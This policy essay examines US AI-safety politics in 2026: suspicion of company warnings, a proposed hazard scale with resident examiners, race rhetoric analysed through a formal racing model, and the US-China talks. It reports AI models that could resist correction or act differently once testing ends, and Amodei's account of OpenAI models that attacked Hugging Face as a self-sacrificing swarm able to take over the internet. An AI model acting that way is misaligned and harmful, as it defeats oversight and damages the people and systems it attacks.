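Many Republicans suspected a commercial motive behind the warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published on 23 September, described members who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest companies selling it, and who saw the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. Their suspicion extends Vance's remarks in Paris about incumbents asking for safety rules and Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wanted to capture its regulators. In October, Hallas's *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (2026) reported critics' more specific complaint that the safety push would sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

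The complaint about open models deserves the most attention, because some rules are impossible for their developers to obey. A company can switch off a closed model when a governor orders a shutdown, but it cannot recall an open one. A law that requires every developer to be able to shut down its models would effectively ban open release, which would benefit companies that sell closed models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not they lobbied for it. The general complaint also applies more to Newsom's plan than to the frontier laws already passed, because the plan would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and a fixed cost burdens a small firm more than a large one.

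Defenders of the rules reply that someone who profits from a warning may still be right. Basu noted that the range of public proposals did not closely match what the laboratories wanted, and a company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for the ban in Sanders's bill. The groups that signed the September letter shared the Republicans' distrust of tech companies but drew the opposite conclusion, that the government should set the standards.

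That is a good answer to the charge that companies want to write their own rules, though officials who write rules still consult the companies that know most about the subject. Officials did so under Trump's voluntary security scheme too, so avoiding the word "safety" did not prevent it. None of these replies addresses the point about open models. A government that wanted open models tested before release could reduce the burden by running and paying for the tests. Some open models would still fail, and their developers would lose something that sellers of closed models keep.

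### A framework that used both words

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, combined the language of safety with that of security. It is unsigned, and a copy is on the Washington Sun's website. Its appeals to courage and to the safety of the American people suggest a politician wrote it, but that is only a guess, so the framework is not evidence of either party's position.

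The proposal rests on a comparison with nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, for which the government defines the hazard and examiners check the safeguards. It has three parts:

- **A public hazard scale.** NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
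- **Resident examiners.** Independent federal staff would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do in large banks, with full access to models and facilities.
- **Rules for military AI.** Systems for high-risk missions would need independent testing before use, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

The framework rates loss of control on the same scale as weapons, so an official could act on it without seeing the model as an enemy agent. The examiners' work would be "strictly focused on national security", and the framework expressly excludes content moderation and business decisions. That wording answers Republicans' complaint since 2025 about censorship. It would also leave examiners no authority to act if they found a model giving dangerous medical advice or marking down job applicants.

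The comparison with pathogens is useful for weapons but weaker for loss of control. Laboratory workers can choose a biosafety level because scientists know how a given virus spreads and how often it kills. Nobody has comparable measurements of how likely a model is to resist correction, and a model that behaves well during a test might behave differently afterwards. The drafters sensibly wanted to test the levels against real incidents, but they describe the incidents so far as near misses, which reveal little about how a severe loss of control would unfold. Resident examiners might help more than the scale, because they would observe a model during its development and not only after it is finished. The requirement to test each military tool for its mission comes close to what safety engineers such as Khlaaf had been asking for.

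### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 are weak evidence of which wording persuades voters. Candidates' wording was not randomly assigned, and only 6% of voters surveyed that spring named AI as one of their two most important issues. Rogers's statement about slowing development was one of many things Michigan voters could like or dislike about him.

The vote did matter directly in California, where Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won the governorship. He has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America. Safety advocates have backed Newsom's recommendations. In Washington, Basu had predicted before the vote that a federal consensus was unlikely until early 2029, whoever won Congress. By 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the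 party had turned its attention to the gravest risks. Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor that states can build on, and the groups that wrote to the Senate in September made the same request about state laws.

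## Whether the language of American dominance feeds the race

Senator Gillibrand argues that clear rules would keep America ahead of China. Like any appeal to leadership, this argument is vulnerable because an opponent can point to the weeks of delay the rules would cause. The problem is worst for a pause or a speed limit, which is meant to delay companies and so looks like losing if the goal is American leadership.

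Some critics have the larger worry that talk of winning makes each country more afraid of coming second, and so more willing to cut corners. That worry needs its own evidence, because advocates could lose arguments in Washington without any laboratory changing how it works.

### Which threat the audience accepts

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who developed the theory of securitisation with colleagues in Copenhagen in the 1990s, argued that an issue becomes a security issue when a person with standing, usually a leader or an official, declares that it threatens the existence of something people value, and the audience accepts this. The speaker can then break the ordinary rules, for example by acting in secret or skipping the usual debate. Because this depends on the audience, an exaggerated danger can become a security issue while a real one is ignored. Buzan and Wæver generally preferred to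 keep issues in normal politics, where people can bargain over trade-offs.

A speaker can present either AI itself or a Chinese victory in AI as the threat. The exceptional measure against a model that breaks into hospitals is to test it or hold it back, whereas the exceptional measure against China getting there first is speed, which turns rules into obstacles. Phrases such as "national security" fit both threats, so listeners decide which one is meant. Trump responded to the threat of a Chinese victory on 21 May 2026, when he postponed his testing order, and to the threat of hacking twelve days later, when he signed a shorter version.

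Researchers had warned about race talk well before 2025. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that both the race narrative and an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They saw some basis for the narrative, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead. They also looked for other ways of describing the rush to build AI that might encourage collaboration.

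### A race with numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition leads teams to take fewer precautions. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

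A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither of which knows how capable either of them is, and μ is 0.8. The largest possible gap in talent is then worth slightly less than the gap between taking every precaution and taking none. Suppose also that *e* is 0.5 and both teams have chosen a safety level of 0.8, so the winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. One team considers lowering its safety by 0.01:

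- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 percentage points. Each extra win replaces a rival's system, worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to this team, with its own, worth 0.8. The expected gain is 0.0125 × 0.4 = 0.005.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change. If *e* rises to 1, a rival's success is worth nothing, so each extra win gains 0.8 and the gain from cutting safety is twice the loss. Both teams keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.4, where the gain and the loss balance again. The chance of disaster triples from 20% to 60%, although the technology and the teams' abilities have not changed.

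With *n* teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 0.8.

| Enmity (*e*) | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 64% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% |

Trump's line that "whoever wins AI wins" is close to a claim that *e* is high, because it implies that the loser gets nothing. The number of teams also matters, and several American companies are racing one another, though talk of American dominance treats the country as one team.

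### The follower's fear

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out that when every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and the care it takes equals its lead divided by *e*.

Suppose America leads China by 0.2, *e* is 0.5, and America chooses a safety level of 0.4. China could still overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2, but its system would then work less than 20% of the time. Letting America win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to China, slightly more than overtaking. If America chose any higher safety level, overtaking would be worth more to China than letting America win.

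An American lead does allow more caution here, since a lead of 0.4 would permit a safety level of 0.8. But that level also depends on China's enmity, *e*. If Chinese leaders came to see an American victory as no better than a catastrophe, *e* would be 1 and America's safety level would fall by half. Doubling both the lead and China's enmity would leave the safety level unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and so did not discuss this, but it follows from their reasoning. An advocate who writes about American dominance to please the White House should therefore also consider how Chinese leaders will read the letter.

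Knowing the size of the gap can also do harm. In the model with two teams, μ at 0.8 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20% when nobody knows anybody's capability and about 49% when everybody does. This result is awkward for advocates who recommended testing foreign models so that officials could judge America's lead. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, qualifies it by finding that rivals may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may start a race to the bottom if they learn they are close. The gap of four to seven months that the British institute measured on hacking tasks seems more like the close case.

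### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues listed several refinements they had not made, such as uncertain information, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They also excluded teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) later modelled how two states' relative knowledge and the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance affect their willingness to cut corners.

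Advocates of reliability would dispute that trade-off. In the 2013 model every precaution slows a team down, but a developer who understands why its system fails may improve it faster, and a hospital may refuse to buy a system that nobody has tested. If precautions help a team win, competition need not discourage them.

The teams in the model also understand the danger. Someone who thinks a disaster is impossible sees no benefit in precautions, however he feels about his rivals, so softer talk about China would not make him more careful. Trump, who calls the warnings a hoax, may be in this position.

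Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether there is a prize at all. She grants that the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If the prize is a Trojan horse, getting it first is not a win. This changes the argument more than lowering *e* does, because self-interest would lead a team that believed this to slow down, even if it loathed its rival.

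The model doesn't explain where enmity comes from, which is its most important omission for advocates. It shows what would follow if talk of dominance made rivals more afraid of losing, but it can't show that such talk has that effect.

### The case for leadership language

The best argument for wanting a lead is that a country without one has no time to be careful. If its rival is a week behind, a month of testing may lose it the race, whereas a country that is a year ahead can spend several months on precautions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a related argument, that somebody will build these systems anyway. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build them may mean that one "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". American voters and courts can put some pressure on an American company but not on a Chinese one.

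Export controls fit this argument well. They widen the lead by slowing the rival, so American companies don't have to neglect safety to stay ahead. A rival that is short of chips might also be more willing to accept limits that apply to both sides.

American dominance was already official policy when advocates wrote to the White House in March 2025. Their silence would have left that language in place and left the argument about leadership to people who wanted no rules. Advocates who believed that testing would help America stay ahead had good reason to say so.

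This is a strong case for modest precautions but a weaker case for large ones, because the American lead seems too short to allow them. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese ones did not slow down, a lead of four to seven months would disappear before the year ended. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead of a few months leaves time for weeks of testing, but a year would require China to slow down too, or export controls that hold China back far more than they seem to have done so far.

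Export controls may also raise China's fear of an American victory. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and of maliciously obstructing other countries' development. A diplomat would probably have made some complaint anyway, so this is weak evidence of real fear. If the fear is real, the controls both ease and intensify the race, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

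A lead also allows more caution only if the leading country is willing to give some of it up. When Trump postponed his order in May 2026, he cited America's lead as his reason for avoiding a delay. By that reasoning, no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down for caution.

### What companies requested in the name of the race

Abiri, a law professor, calls trading oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds that companies used national security to ask for lighter rules in their March 2025 submissions to the White House. Google described a "global AI competition" and wanted Washington to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI argued that state rules could hurt the economy and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. In Congress, Senator Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation"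 without "European-style regulations". Abiri concludes that once policymakers equate leadership with security, leniency becomes "the only patriotic option".

The submissions show companies citing the race when they ask for lighter rules. They are weaker evidence that the race created those requests, because companies usually want lighter rules. Abiri's own history includes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which prepared him to warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Anthropic had used the same language to ask for more government testing.

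The race argument has not always succeeded. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress did not enact the ban, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. Abiri's claim that race talk puts pressure on regulators is more persuasive than the claim that it can defeat them.

Abiri finds a "comparable, though not identical" pattern in China. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict rules on content. This fits the idea that each government is loosening rules for fear of the other. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders can't see Beijing's internal debates, which makes this evidence more circumstantial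 than the American record.

### Trump at the United Nations, and the talks with Xi

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that America would keep leading "safely and responsibly" while the Justice Department watched the technology, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had just asked the leading countries to share information about new risks and support "responsible pacing". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had rejected.

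Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, quotes Trump's reasons at more length. Trump compared people who fear AI to those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. His reasons, then, were that he distrusted international bodies, wanted growth and did not believe the warnings. He did mention leadership, but none of the quoted reasons depends on beating China. Advocates would have faced the same objections even if they had avoided the word "leadership" for two years.

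Three days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence". The next round of talks was due in November. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control.

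The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that Trump had turned down wider cooperation by 2 October. He instead offered a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

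The talks are some evidence against the gloomiest view of race rhetoric, since two leaders who both want to be first still agreed to tell each other about accidents. But they announced no limits on what either country may build. Xi's remark about human control is also weak evidence, because China gives up little by recommending caution and would benefit if only the Americans took the advice. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges" and to master advanced chips. He seems to want both safety and the lead, as most American politicians do.

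### Amodei's change of position

Amodei is the clearest case of someone who argued for an American lead and later asked for a slowdown. In July 2023 he warned a Senate subcommittee of grave threats to national security within two or three years, but argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

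His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, even sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

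Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

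Amodei also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, so they could have done little with the extra time. That reason stops applying as models improve, but the one he gave the Senate in 2023 applies as long as China is competing, and it still limits what he asks for. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

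Both sides can cite Amodei as an example. He had spent years arguing for an American lead and still persuaded the Republican Mike Rogers that development had to slow down, so leadership language did not commit him to racing. But his plan still requires that lead, and leadership language makes the plan's hardest step, an agreement with China, harder to win support for.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, explains the race differently. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is winning that race as it prepares to go public. If Karpf is right, much of the pressure would remain even if China stopped building AI, because American companies would still be competing for customers and investors. Talk of China would then matter mainly as a defence against regulation.

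### What advocates could have added

Talk of an AI race began long before safety advocates adopted it. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes that in 2017 Vladimir Putin said the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and that China aimed to lead by 2030. According to the 2024 article *Yellow Techno-Peril*, rhetoric about an arms race between America and China had grown more prominent over the previous five years. In those years safety advocates argued against racing. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, set out a "Race Avoidance" principle, under which developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards".

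The letters of 2025 can't have started the race, but they could have strengthened it. A senator who discounts a company's warning about China might believe the same warning from a group with a reputation for caution. The change of language also quieted some people who used to argue that racing was itself the danger. Chinese officials may have concluded that even the cautious Americans wanted dominance.

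The most serious accusation comes from Khlaaf and Myers West, who argue that "AI safety" organisations, along with the companies, have used a supposed arms race to speed up military adoption, sacrificing safeguards. They show that some of these groups share the arms-race argument. Showing that defence officials acted because of these groups would take other evidence, such as memos or testimony in which an official cites a safety group as a reason for dropping a safeguard.

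Research on the companies' own language has the same limit. Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, and found a general increase in excessive trust in technology after ChatGPT appeared. He declined to speculate about the effect on society, because such effects are notoriously hard to establish without extensive empirical work.

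Historians could look for Chinese officials quoting American safety groups as proof of American intentions. The complaints that Abiri collects are about governments instead. An experiment could also test whether leadership language makes it harder to ask for a slowdown later. Researchers would show randomly assigned groups the same testing bill, with an argument about either safety or leadership, and then ask everyone whether they would support a six-month pause. If the leadership group were clearly less willing, the wording would have a drawback that ordinary polls about the bill would miss.

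On the evidence so far, advocates probably contributed little to the race itself. The president, senators and the companies were already using the language with far larger audiences, and the companies had commercial reasons to hurry. Advocates more plausibly made their own later requests harder to defend, though the September 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that they can drop the language.

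### Patriotic arguments for restraint

Some people argue for caution on behalf of their country without urging it to race. Chauncey Starr, whose limits on nuclear risk Khlaaf and Myers West recommend, had helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. He still proposed those limits while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West apply the same thinking to AI, arguing that weaker safety thresholds may themselves put America at a disadvantage against China, because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems in its armed forces.

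CNAS wrote in 2019 that the narrative of an arms race reflected "a mistaken view of the risks from AI" and created new risks. It argued that falling behind was not the real danger for any country. Abiri accepts that policies should be judged by national security, and argues that rules pass that test because without them dangerous abilities spread to everyone, including America's enemies. He accuses companies and politicians of trying to convince the public that "recklessness is patriotism".

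Republicans have made similar arguments in plainer words. Senator Hawley presented his testing bill as a way to put Americans first, and Governor Sanders of Arkansas wanted to protect children and communities. Both arguments are about protecting the American people rather than the country's rank. An advocate can tell the difference by asking whether an argument would still hold if China gave up AI. Hawley's would, while Gillibrand's would lose much of its force.

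Presenting restraint as patriotic doesn't remove the question of what China will do. Six weeks of testing is a short enough delay that an advocate can defend it on domestic grounds alone. But if the proposal is a long pause, a senator who wants to protect Americans will reasonably ask what happens if Chinese companies carry on. The advocate would need an answer, such as an agreement with inspections.
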